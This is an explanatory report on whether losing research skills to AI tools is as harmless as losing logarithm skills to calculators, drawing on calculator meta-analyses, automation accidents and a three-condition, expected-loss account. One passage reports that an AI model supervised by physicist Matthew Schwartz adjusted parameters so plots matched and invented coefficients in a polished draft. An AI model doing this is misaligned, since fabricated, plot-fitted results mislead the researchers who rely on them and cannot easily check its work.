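# When losing a skill to a reliable tool is harmless: the calculator objection

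## What the calculator objection claims

The calculator objection is the argument that worry about losing skills to artificial intelligence is misplaced, because earlier generations lost skills to calculators without harm. The usual example is arithmetic with logarithms, which nearly every scientist and engineer once practiced and almost none could now do by hand.

### Logarithms, slide rules and calculators

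The common logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10³ = 1,000. Multiplying two powers of 10 means adding their exponents, so a person with a printed table of logarithms can replace a multiplication with an addition:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

*When Slide Rules Ruled* (Stoll, 2006) gives the example of multiplying 3.8 by 6.61 with logarithms. You look up the two logarithms, about 0.58 and 0.82, and add them to get 1.40. You then search the table for the number whose logarithm is 1.40, which is about 25.12 (long multiplication gives 25.118). Similarly, division becomes subtraction, and taking a square root becomes dividing by two. The method saves very little work here but a great deal in a long calculation with many digits. John Napier published it in 1614, and the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace later wrote that it "doubles the life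 of the astronomer", in a passage that ACM Ubiquity reprints.

Around 1622 William Oughtred made a slide rule by laying two logarithmic scales next to each other. Sliding one along the other added two lengths and so multiplied two numbers. The user no longer needed a table or even had to know what a logarithm was. A standard model gave only about three digits and did not show the decimal point, so a reading of 3.46 might mean 34.6 or 3,460. Competent users therefore worked out a rough answer first and compared it with the reading.

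Hewlett-Packard's HP-35, the first pocket scientific calculator, went on sale in 1972 for $395 and gave ten-digit answers at the press of a key. The company aimed to sell 10,000 that year and sold 100,000, according to *Sparking Innovation*, a museum account from The Henry Ford. Slide rules had been used for three and a half centuries, but they went out of use in a few years, and Keuffel & Esser, a leading maker, shut down its engraving machines in 1975.

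### The argument in premises

The calculator objection is a response to a worry that is widespread among people who already work with AI. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people are often more capable with AI than they were before and may be less capable when they work alone, but field evidence for that decline is still thin.

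Against this, people usually put the objection in a line or two. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *The calculator analogy*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". (Altman added that AI is a more extreme version of the same thing.) A blog post on the end of the slide rule, Computational Complexity's *The Calculator Transition* (2026), has an even shorter form: using one is now a lost art, and "Civilization survived." Spelled out for research, the argument runs:

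1. People lost earlier skills, such as calculating with logarithms, to tools.
2. No serious harm followed.
3. AI research tools are relevantly similar to those earlier tools.
4. Therefore, losing research skills to AI research tools is harmless.

In this report, an AI research tool is a trained model, or an agent built on one, that people use to search literature, write code, analyze data, predict results or prove theorems. Skill offloading means giving such a tool a task that a person could do, or would otherwise have learned to do.

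To decide which similarities count as relevant in premise 3, we first have to explain why the loss of logarithms did no harm. Perhaps it did none simply because calculators met the need better than people had, in which case any sufficiently good AI tool qualifies. But if the loss was harmless because calculators were dependable in ways that people could check, a tool might be very useful and still fall outside the precedent.

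A more modest version of the objection only assigns the burden of proof. In the blog essay *No, AI won't deskill students*, carlolc argues that offloading is the sensible default and that anyone who wants to protect a particular skill must make the case for it. Unlike the four-line argument, this position can still hold if there are some exceptions.

Those who regard skill loss as ordinary progress defend all three premises, and they can cite classroom studies in which calculators did little or no damage to pupils' mathematics. Critics disagree about where the argument fails. Those who think offloading is safe only under certain conditions accept the history but reject premise 3. For example, Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that a calculator cannot formulate a model or construct a proof, so students still had to learn to do both, whereas generative AI offers plausible output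 at every level of the work. Researchers who study automation doubt that premise 2 holds in general, since pilots and plant operators have lost skills they later needed when the machinery failed. Labor-process theorists, who study how employers organize and control work, also doubt premise 2, but because they think a worker who loses pay or control along with a skill has been harmed, however good the product. Some philosophers of mind would challenge premise 1, because if a trusted tool can become part of its user's mind, the user with the tool still has the skill.

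A few critics do not accept premise 2 even for the calculator. In *Spare Capacity*, Kotsko thinks the people who warned against calculators were right, because mental arithmetic has declined, and with it the sense of what "sounds right" that would alert someone to a mistyped figure. He offers this as an observation and allows that the trade may have been worthwhile. Still, it shows that "no serious harm" is a judgment about which losses count as serious.

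### Four meanings of losing a skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person, an occupation or a community. The term covers four different events, and the logarithm case is better evidence about some of them than about others.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "de-skilling" for cases where a learner loses a skill they once had because they stopped using it. The remedy is simple in principle, since the learner can start practicing again. The loss also tends to be noticeable, because the learner's performance can be compared with what it was before.

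Newcomers may never learn the skill, which leaves them nothing to refresh. An engineering teacher at the University of Houston remarks that none of his students can use a slide rule and that nobody would think of teaching them. The difference between losing a skill and never learning it is central to Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an astrophysicist's essay. If every AI company went bankrupt tomorrow, the author writes, colleagues who had trained before the tools arrived would be slower but "would not be lost." An imagined student who has passed every task to an AI agent for a year would be back at the start of the degree. In the meantime, that student can produce the same paper as someone who has the skill, so counting papers would not reveal the loss.

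An occupation may stop needing a skill. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) notes that "computer" was a job title for two centuries before it meant a machine. The job disappeared even though many people could still have done it. Carlolc would not call this deskilling, because once nobody needs to do long division on paper, losing the ability does no harm.

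Finally, a skill may be lost to everyone. That has not happened to calculating logarithms. In *The HP-35 Design*, Cochran (2011) lists power series, polynomial expansions, continued fractions and Chebyshev polynomials as possible algorithms for the calculator, all too slow for its hardware. He chose a method of repeated pseudo-division and pseudo-multiplication that Henry Briggs had described in 1624. So while millions of users stopped calculating logarithms themselves, a few designers had to understand the calculation better than most of those users ever had. Even the slide rule is only loosely a lost art, since Stoll's article includes a paper one to cut out, with instructions.

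Individuals forgot logarithms, newcomers didn't learn them and occupations moved on, but a small group kept the knowledge, so the precedent is not evidence that a skill can safely disappear altogether. These partial losses can also become total without anyone forgetting anything, if the people who have the skill retire and their replacements never learned it. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* describes a PhD program as one of the main ways a discipline reproduces itself, and reports one researcher's fear that using AI systems as "proxy graduate students" puts that at risk.

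### Doing a task, checking it and choosing it

Multiplying with logarithms takes several skills. Doing the task means looking up the logarithms 0.58 and 0.82, adding them and reading off the product, 25.12. Checking the result means noticing that 4 times 7 is 28, so 25.12 is plausible and 251.2 is not. Another skill is recognizing that the problem calls for this multiplication. Voinea and colleagues divide work with a tool in much the same way, into input, transformation and output. A calculator can add up a restaurant bill and divide it among friends, but the friends must decide which numbers to add and why to divide, and then interpret the answer.

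In principle, the calculator took over only the calculating. In practice, people also got somewhat worse at checking, because they had been learning it as a by-product of calculating without one. Slide-rule users had to estimate every answer to place the decimal point. Calculators display the point, so their users no longer get that practice automatically, and *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* concludes that teachers have to provide it deliberately. Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools* relays stories from teachers of quantitative methods whose students did not notice that a spreadsheet result was wrong by three orders of magnitude and had the wrong sign. These are anecdotes, but an estimate would have caught the errors they describe.

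Carlolc thinks the ability to check work is easily separated from the ability to produce it, since a good editor can say what is wrong with a novel they could never have written, and producing work is only one way of learning to judge it. The Ergosphere essay describes a real case that suggests otherwise. The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised the AI model Claude through a theoretical calculation and had a complete, professional-looking draft in three days. When he read it, he found that the model had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. According to the essay, he caught this because he had computed similar terms by hand for many years. That explanation is plausible, but Schwartz also had long experience of judging physics, and a single case can't show which kind of experience let him catch the errors.

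Choosing raises a further difficulty for premise 3. In the Computational Complexity post, the blogger describes using his father's slide rule in a school chemistry exam and getting badly inaccurate numbers. The teacher gave him credit anyway because the formulas were right. The slide rule handled the arithmetic and the exam tested the chemistry, but AI can now do the chemistry too, as the post notes. The mathematician Terence Tao expects people to move up a level. According to *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), OpenAI's summary of his views, the scarce skills become choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. It is less certain that these will remain with people. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that earlier tools automated particular steps and left humans to judge the results, while AI can carry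 out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its errors.

### Three conditions for a harmless loss

The objection's main critics agree that losing logarithms was harmless and offer an explanation of why, in the form of three conditions.

- The tool is a verified tool, meaning that someone has established its accuracy by adequate testing on the kind of task people use it for, or by proof against a specification (a statement, independent of the tool, of which output is correct for each input).
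- Its errors are detectable failures, which users or others are likely to notice before they do serious harm.
- Fallback competence survives, so that some person or group can notice the tool's error, repair it, or do the work without the tool.

None of the three requires a perfect tool, and the HP-35 was not perfect. Hewlett-Packard's *HP-35 Errata* lists its faults. The calculator correctly gave the natural logarithm of 2.02 as 0.7030975114, but applying the exponential key to that number gave an answer up to one percent off 2.02. It gave the arc sine of 0.0002 as half its true value. The right answers did not depend on the machine, anyone with good tables could check its results, and engineers at the company knew enough to correct the chips. Laporte (2006) puts sales at about 25,000 when the exponential fault was discovered in 1972. Corrected machines shipped from January 1973, but only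 about 5,000 owners sent theirs back, so most of the early machines kept their faults, though their owners could at least know which inputs to avoid.

### Why the question matters in science

If someone splits a bill wrongly, the others at the table will probably point it out. Scientists, however, mostly use results they did not produce and will never reproduce, such as measured constants, theorems and analysis code. An error missed by the group that produced a result therefore passes into the work of people who have no particular reason to look for it, and the community relies on someone being able to find it.

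This is why several writers treat research as a special case. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that society might give up the ability to drive for safety and convenience, but argues that people must keep enough working knowledge of science to evaluate an unexpected result from an AI system. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) focuses on peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before publication. If new scholars never learn to question a result, reviewers will have to rely on AI-written reviews. Journals would then risk losing an independent check, which is a second way to get or test a result that does not share the likely errors of the first.

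*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* answers a version of the calculator objection, that science loses understanding all the time and has absorbed every loss so far. Its answer uses the example of the four-color theorem, according to which four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or merely a demonstration that the theorem was true. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI system may find a proof whose strategy no person understands, and mathematicians could then be sure that a theorem is true without being able to explain why.

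## The case for treating skill loss as ordinary progress

Defenders of the calculator objection judge a skill by its purpose. Children spend months learning long division and need practice to keep it up. Once a calculator supplies the answers, people can spend that time on something harder.

### Keeping a skill only while people need it

Carlolc presents this as a dilemma about any task a student might give an AI system. If the system does the task badly, a student who relies on it will get poor marks and will want to learn the skill to get better ones. If the system does the task reliably well, the student no longer needs the skill and loses nothing by lacking it. A third case is awkward for this argument, because students can need a skill but put off finding out until it is too late to learn it. Carlolc blames this on marking that lets fluent but empty work pass, which was a problem at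 universities long before AI.

The first half of the dilemma holds only if someone can recognize bad work. A teacher who knows the answer can do that. In research, often nobody knows the answer yet, so a weak result may go unnoticed, and the researcher then has no reason to learn the missing skill.

Many historical examples support the second half. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Appiah (2025) describes how sailors who had sextants stopped learning to read the sky in detail, and how satellite navigation later displaced the sextant. Owners of a Model T had to patch tubes and set the ignition timing by ear, while drivers today can ignore what is under the hood. Each time, he writes, "individual virtuosity waned, but overall performance advanced." Whole occupations also come and go. The economist Autor (2024) points out that typesetting once commanded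 a premium and that there were no software engineers until software was invented.

Appiah applies the same test of overall performance to medicine. He accepts that doctors who had worked with an AI system became worse at spotting polyps without it, but weighs this against pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 percent. If doctors find more cancers with AI, he argues, refusing its help out of pride is irresponsible. This is the most persuasive form of the progress argument because it shows a net gain even after counting the lost skill. The conclusion holds as long as doctors have the system when they need it.

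He also doubts that people ever had all the skills they relied on. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he trusted many results he had not re-derived. A mathematician who takes a lemma from an AI tool is, in one respect, doing the same. But other mathematicians had worked out the results Wiles used and could defend them if challenged, so he was relying on other people's skill, which is different from relying on a skill that nobody has.

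### Errors in printed tables

People who calculated by hand made many mistakes, which are easy to forget when comparing a new tool with the human skill it replaces. According to the Computer History Museum, engineers, astronomers, bankers, insurers and sailors navigating by the stars all depended on printed tables that were very unreliable.

In 1821 Charles Babbage and John Herschel were checking astronomical tables for the newly formed Astronomical Society. Two human computers had calculated the figures separately, and the two sets kept disagreeing. Babbage exclaimed that he wished to God the calculations "had been executed by steam". *Automatic Computation* says that almost all historical accounts trace his calculating engines to the wish to get rid of such errors. By June 1822 he had built a small model, but he only ever completed part of the full-size machine. Collier and MacLachlan,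 in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, quote his announcement that the machinery would also set the type, so that no printed copy could contain an error.

Even the corrections contained errors. The Nautical Almanac for 1832 listed an error in Taylor's logarithm tables but gave the wrong angle, 4° 18′ 3″. The 1833 edition changed it to 14° 18′ 2″, which was also wrong. The 1836 edition gave the correct angle, 14° 18′ 3″, in an erratum of the erratum of the errata. In 1947 a mathematics journal was still running a column called *Mathematical Tables—Errata*, and when Cambridge reissued Henry Briggs's logarithms in 1952, it included six folio pages of errors.

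The skill that calculators displaced was a poor way of getting right answers, so a defender can fairly say that its loss made science more accurate. When people calculated with printed tables, they found mistakes by comparing calculations that different people had done. Babbage warned that errors in a published table were especially dangerous because people working independently from the same table would agree on the same wrong answer. Early HP-35 calculators posed the same danger because they all got the same exponentials wrong, whereas a clerk's slip affected only one calculation.

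### Earlier alarms, from writing to calculators

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century B.C.E., Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Thoth, who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory. Thamus refuses it because he says it will make people forgetful and lead them to mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. Appiah remarks that we know of this complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Appiah thinks the king had a point, since bards in oral cultures memorized whole epics and writing made that unnecessary. But writing also made reliable history, jurisprudence and science possible.

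Pocket calculators produced a similar dispute in the 1970s. Voinea and colleagues cite press reports of teachers who feared that children wouldn't be able to count if the batteries died. Some educators welcomed the prospect of a similar loss of skill. MCATA's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection for mathematics teachers in Alberta, reprinted an article from an American teachers' journal under the title "Computational Skill is Passé".

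Defenders of this view take such episodes as a reason to discount the present alarm. They are a weak reason, because the people who raised the earlier alarms were often right about what would disappear. Few people today can recite an epic. Thamus misjudged how much that loss would matter, which depends on the skill and on what replaces it. For calculators, at least, researchers later tested the fears.

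### What the calculator studies found

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports on hand-held calculators in American schools, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. This kind of meta-analysis converts the results of separate studies to a common scale and averages them. Hembree and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the calculator findings in 1986, and Aimee Ellington published a meta-analysis of 54 studies, many of them newer, in 2003.

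The common scale is the effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of pupils with and without calculators, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A positive effect size means the calculator group scored higher. The figures below come from *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review of the evidence for English schools.

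| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation skills, calculators barred from the test | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation skills, calculators allowed in the test | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33 studies) | +0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 (56 studies) | +0.20 (12 studies) |

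The top row matters most for a worry about deskilling. On tests that barred calculators, pupils who had learned with them did slightly better than other pupils in the older analysis and about the same in the newer one. An effect of 0.14 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, if scores follow a bell curve. The figures in the second row are larger but harder to interpret, because a pupil who takes a calculator into an arithmetic test will get more sums right whatever the lessons were like.

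Fourth grade, when pupils are nine or ten, was an exception. Across seven studies, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 on tests without calculators, which would put an average pupil at about the 44th percentile. The effect was small but statistically significant, and Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade appeared to damage basic skills. For low-attaining pupils, the effect was −0.11 and not statistically significant.

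Two later meta-analyses support the same conclusion but add less. Ellington's second, in 2006, covered graphing calculators without built-in algebra. Voinea and colleagues summarize it with the two earlier ones and report that pupils who practiced with calculators but took tests without them gained little and lost nothing, while those who had calculators for both improved consistently. Li and Ma (2010), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Computer Technology*, drew 85 effect sizes from 46 studies of 36,793 learners and found a positive effect on mathematics achievement. Hodgen and colleagues give the average effect as 0.28 but warn that it is hard to interpret because it combines so many technologies.

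Most of the studies that Ellington combined tested pupils immediately after the lessons. Too few tested them again later to establish how much they had retained or whether they could use it in another subject. Tests at the end of a course can't show whether the fear about batteries was justified, because that fear concerned adults who had relied on a calculator for years.

### Pupils who still learned arithmetic

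The bigger difficulty is that the studies did not test what happens when schools stop teaching a skill. Hembree's finding concerned calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". Both groups of pupils had arithmetic lessons, and one also had calculators. The results show that adding a tool does little harm when schools keep teaching the skill.

In 1999 Anthony Ralston argued for abolishing pencil-and-paper arithmetic. In a publication of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, he conceded that this might seem perverse when people were so worried about American pupils' results, but insisted that he meant it. The meta-analyses include no trial of his proposal, which would require a group of children who never learned written arithmetic and a comparison years later, perhaps in algebra or physics.

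Pupils in England's Calculator-Aware Number project had calculators throughout primary school, and their teachers put less weight on approved written methods. A follow-up study in 1998 found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it and used calculators less than a control group. But their teachers had explicitly taught them to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. The project therefore replaced some written arithmetic with mental arithmetic, and the children still learned to calculate without a calculator.

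Other evidence suggests that the effect of calculators depends on what pupils already know. In an experiment described by Vanderbilt University (2008), third graders practiced multiplication either by working out the answers or by getting them from a calculator. Pupils who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers, but the method made no difference for those who already knew some. International test data from 2007 show a similar divide by age. Nine- and ten-year-olds did worse in countries that left calculator use unrestricted than in those that limited or banned it, while pupils four years older did better with unrestricted use than under a ban. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because countries differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the experiment and with the advice in the Education Endowment Foundation's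 *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* that calculators help provided pupils also learn mental methods.

This evidence is consistent with Carlolc's position, because the essay makes an exception for things that people learn best early, before they have a machine to rely on, and early arithmetic looks like a good example. The evidence gives much less support to the simpler argument that losing a skill to a calculator did no harm, so losing research skills to AI will do none either. The classroom studies had control groups, but they didn't test the loss of a skill, because the pupils kept it. Most people did give up calculating with logarithms, but nobody ran a controlled comparison.

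### Inputs, transformation and outputs

Voinea and colleagues distinguish between inputs, transformation and outputs. A calculator takes over only the transformation and leaves the inputs and outputs to its user. For example, a medical student who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure must still decide which patients to compare and whether the difference is large enough to matter.

A language model can take over all three stages. It can suggest the comparison, run the analysis and write a paragraph interpreting the result. Students could always get a friend to frame a problem for them, but they could not get a calculator to do it. Voinea and colleagues hold that learning requires the student to keep some responsibility at at least one stage. A language model, unlike a calculator, lets the student give up responsibility at every stage.

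They describe two further differences that make the last stage harder. A number on a calculator's display still needs interpreting, whereas a model's polished paragraph looks finished, which tempts the reader to accept it. A calculator also follows fixed, heavily tested rules, so its answer is right if the inputs are right, but a model can respond to a sensible request with something fluent and false. The user of a language model therefore has more checking to do, and the model also offers to do that checking.

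Voinea and colleagues think the comparison with calculators is useful but insufficient, yet they do not conclude that students should avoid language models. They report that four recent meta-analyses of language models in education found mostly positive effects on achievement. Most of those trials lasted only weeks and had no follow-up. In one study, students who revised a draft written by AI showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote their papers alone, which suggests that people can leave drafting to a model and still do the rest themselves.

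The worry about outputs is not entirely new either. Appiah tells of the MIT physicist Victor Weisskopf, whose colleagues brought him printouts of their computer simulations. He told them that the computer understood the answer, but he did not think they did. Scientists could stop thinking about their results well before machines began interpreting results for them. Still, the three-part division limits what the calculator precedent shows. The precedent is good evidence about handing over the transformation but almost no evidence about handing over the other two stages, because calculator users still had to do those themselves.

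### Moving up to choosing and judging

Defenders reply that people will do more of the first and last stages as machines take over the middle one. Appiah cites a 2024 study in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, spent less time producing code and more time assessing it. He argues that expertise moves from writing the first draft to editing it, and that a skilled person remains accountable for the result.

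This raises the question of how people would learn to judge work they no longer produce. Carlolc regards producing work as only one way to learn this, and suggests that students could judge the machine's work and have a teacher correct their mistakes. That seems feasible where the teacher has reliable answers. It would be harder at the edge of a research field, where the teacher may be no better able to judge the work than the student.

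In an experiment Appiah describes, adding a human judge to an AI system improved the work only where the human was already good at the task. People were better than the system at sorting pictures of similar wrens and woodpeckers, and when they could see its suggestions, the pair beat either one alone. With fake hotel reviews, the system was better than the people, who overruled it too often and made the results worse. Appiah says that collaboration presupposes competence, and he worries about students who never acquire any.

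He also names a loss that he would not accept as progress. If people learned to frame questions to suit a system and to pick from the plausible replies it offers, they would be giving up judgment, which he counts among the capacities that make us human. Even a sympathetic account of deskilling therefore depends on people continuing to choose and judge, because that is the work they are supposed to move up to.

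### Whether general abilities would decline

A broader fear is that people who offload enough tasks will become less intelligent in general. In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn for particular tasks, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They agree that skills are at risk. Based on trials that withdrew AI help, they expect that handing over all the practice will prevent people from acquiring a skill and erode one they already have.

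Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities, because these have proved hard to change. If deliberate exercise barely improves these abilities, they reason, offloading may barely reduce them. People who train on a memory exercise get better at that exercise and at little else. Where training does have a wider effect, it seems to help people use their mental resources more efficiently without increasing those resources.

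Training studies offer only some reassurance, because they test whether extra practice raises an ability above its normal level. An ability that doesn't improve with extra practice could still decline after decades of disuse. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what years of offloading would do, particularly if it began in early childhood.

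The training studies also give some reason to doubt a common reply to the progress argument, that mental exercise builds abilities with many other uses. A reader of carlolc's essay makes this reply about writing essays, and compares it to lifting weights, which still benefits you even if a machine can do it. A defender can therefore argue that people who gave up essays or long division would lose little beyond those skills. But the finding also means that general cleverness can't replace learning the particular skill. A scientist with an excellent memory who never learned statistics would still struggle to notice that an AI tool had chosen the wrong test.

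## The view that offloading is safe only under three conditions

According to the conditional reply, losing the skill of calculating with logarithms did no harm because calculators had been verified, their failures were usually detectable, and people were still competent enough to manage without them. A tool that doesn't meet these conditions might also be harmless, but the history of the calculator gives no reason to expect it.

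### When a calculator supports an ability and when it displaces one

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, distinguishes three effects a tool can have on human mental work. Enhancement improves the user's abilities, replacement leaves them unchanged, and displacement harms them. The same calculator can have different effects on different people.

Guest classes a calculator as displacement for a child who can read numerals and press keys but has not learned to add, because it is a way to avoid learning. If the numbers were too large for the machine, an adult who can add would split the sum into parts or finish it on paper, but the child would be stuck. For the adult, Guest classes the calculator as a neutral replacement. Guest concedes in a footnote that skill at long division may fade, but says that we tolerate this. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly holds that calculators do little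 or no damage to adults who already know arithmetic.

Osano turns this point about timing into a rule, "construct before you delegate". Students should build the knowledge they need to understand and check a type of work before they routinely hand it to AI. Osano leaves open whether learning has to happen in this order or universities have just taught mathematics that way so far.

Guest classes using language models to write essays as displacement, without distinguishing between users. This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of calculators, since an experienced writer seems to be in much the same position as the numerate adult. But Guest also points out that the result of a calculation is "formally well-specified and verifiable", while a chatbot's user can't be sure that the answer is the one they wanted. So prior skill may not be enough, and the three conditions also cover the tool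 and its errors.

### Knowing how accurate the tool is

The first condition is that the tool has been verified, because people can't sensibly decide whether to rely on something without knowing how often it goes wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes a "blind" user, who can't see how large the tool's error is on the task at hand. In the model, the value of each use falls linearly as the error grows, reaching zero when the error equals the user's tolerance. A blind user can only compare the average error with their tolerance. If the average is acceptable, they adopt the tool for everything, including the tasks on which it does more harm than good. So the tool has to be tested on the kind of task people will use it for.

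NASA faced this problem when electronic computers took over trajectory calculations. Katherine Johnson, who had been doing them by hand, recalled in an interview quoted by Guest that her colleagues asked her to check the computer's trajectory. She did, and it was correct. NASA already had someone who could catch an error and redo the work, but it lacked grounds for trusting the computer, and Johnson's calculation provided some.

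Suppose a laboratory uses an AI tool to transcribe old notebooks, and only this condition fails. Each transcribed page appears beside its scan, so mistakes are easy to see, and anyone can retype a line. But nobody has measured the tool's accuracy, and it garbles three pages in ten. The staff catch and correct every mistake, but this takes longer than typing the pages from scratch would have.

### Noticing an error in time

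The second condition is that failures are detectable, because even experts can't repair an error that nobody has noticed. Osano distinguishes quick, bounded checks from open-ended ones. Suppose a tool returns *v* as an eigenvector of a matrix *A*, meaning that *A* only stretches or shrinks *v* by some factor λ. A student who doesn't know how to find *v* can still multiply *A* by *v* and see whether the result is λ*v*. No such calculation shows whether a population is better described by exponential growth or by growth that levels off, and judging that takes nearly as much competence as building the model.

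A shipping accident shows how this condition can fail even when the crew know how to navigate. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, the US accident investigators' report, puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

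Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and does not correct for wind or current. It signaled the change by chirping for one second and showing two short codes on a small screen. The officers knew what the codes meant but testified that they had not seen them, and the autopilot followed the false position for more than 30 hours.

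The bridge had Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of the GPS, which gave the right position when the master had it checked after the grounding. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the officer on the last watch regarded Loran as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The investigators also blamed inadequate standards for designing and testing such bridge systems.

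Whether people catch an error also depends on what they expect of the tool. In *Treat AI as a slide rule, not a calculator*, Bernoff recalls his father's chemistry exams in the 1970s. If the right answer was 3.72 grams, most students with slide rules came within a few hundredths of a gram. Many students with calculators got it exactly right, but quite a few gave absurd answers, such as 24 kilograms. These errors should have been easy to spot, though the account is a recollection rather than a count. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites measured results from medical imaging, where inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was misleading.

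Using a second AI system to check the first may help less than it seems to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that if the two tend to fail in the same way, more errors can get through even when the amount of work counted as verified stays the same.

### Being able to repair the work

The third condition, fallback competence, matters because noticing a failure doesn't fix it. In a 1976 paper summarized by MITRE, Curry and Gai divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying what went wrong, and correcting it. People can manage the first step and still fail, as in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, a case included in Collins's *Getting the right human-machine mix*. After a problem with the airspeed readings, the autopilot suddenly disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly an otherwise sound plane. They could tell that the automation had stopped, but they did not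 recover the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

People must also already have this competence when the tool fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 will fall to 0.73 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1, they would have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Retraining people after a failure is therefore enough only if the work can wait or someone else can do it.

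Some regulators require people to keep practicing. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. These rules don't settle whether every scientist needs comparable practice, or only some.

### The expected loss from using a tool

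A simple model shows how the conditions affect one another. It resembles the method of Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, who chose between a person and a machine by weighing the probability of each kind of mistake against its cost. For a single use of a tool, let:

- B be the benefit of using it
- p be the probability of an error
- d be the chance that someone catches the error
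- r be the chance that someone can repair an error once it is caught
- c be the cost of the repair
- L be the loss from an error left standing

The expected loss is:

p[(1 − d)L + d((1 − r)L + rc)]

The first term inside the brackets covers errors that nobody catches, and the second covers errors that someone catches, whether or not they can repair them. Offloading is worthwhile as long as B is greater than the expected loss. The numbers in this table are invented, with B = 1 and c = 5 throughout.

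| Case | p | d | r | L | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Users catch fewer errors | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 2.44 | No |
| Same users, more accurate tool | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Nobody can repair an error | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 5.00 | No |
| Frequent errors, all repaired | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.50 | No |
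| Almost perfect tool, no checks | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.0000001 | Yes |
| Same tool, enormous stakes | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0 | 10¹⁰ | 10.00 | No |

The conditions trade off, so none of them is strictly necessary. When the error rate is one in a billion and the loss from an error is moderate, it hardly matters whether anyone can catch or repair an error. It matters much more with the enormous loss in the last row, where catching and repairing every error would cut the expected loss from 10 to almost nothing. Detection and repair depend on each other more closely, because the formula can be rewritten as p[(1 − dr)L + drc], in which d and r appear only as a product. Improving either one therefore makes no difference if the other is zero.

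Verification does not appear in the formula, but people need it to know p. The careful users in the first row would lose out if the error rate were 6% instead of 5%, because their expected loss would be about 1.13. An unverified tool may still be worth using, but its users can't tell whether it is.

The model treats an error that someone catches but can't repair as being as harmful as one nobody noticed, whereas a scientist can often just discard the result. It also leaves out the burden of checking and of false alarms, which makes careful use look easier than it is.

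### How a worthwhile tool can become harmful

The first two rows of the table differ only in the share of the tool's errors that people catch, which is 95% in one and 60% in the other. With the other numbers fixed, offloading stops being worthwhile once d falls below about 0.94, so a small decline from 95% is enough. If relying on the tool makes people worse at catching its mistakes, a good decision to adopt it can become a bad one even if the tool stays the same.

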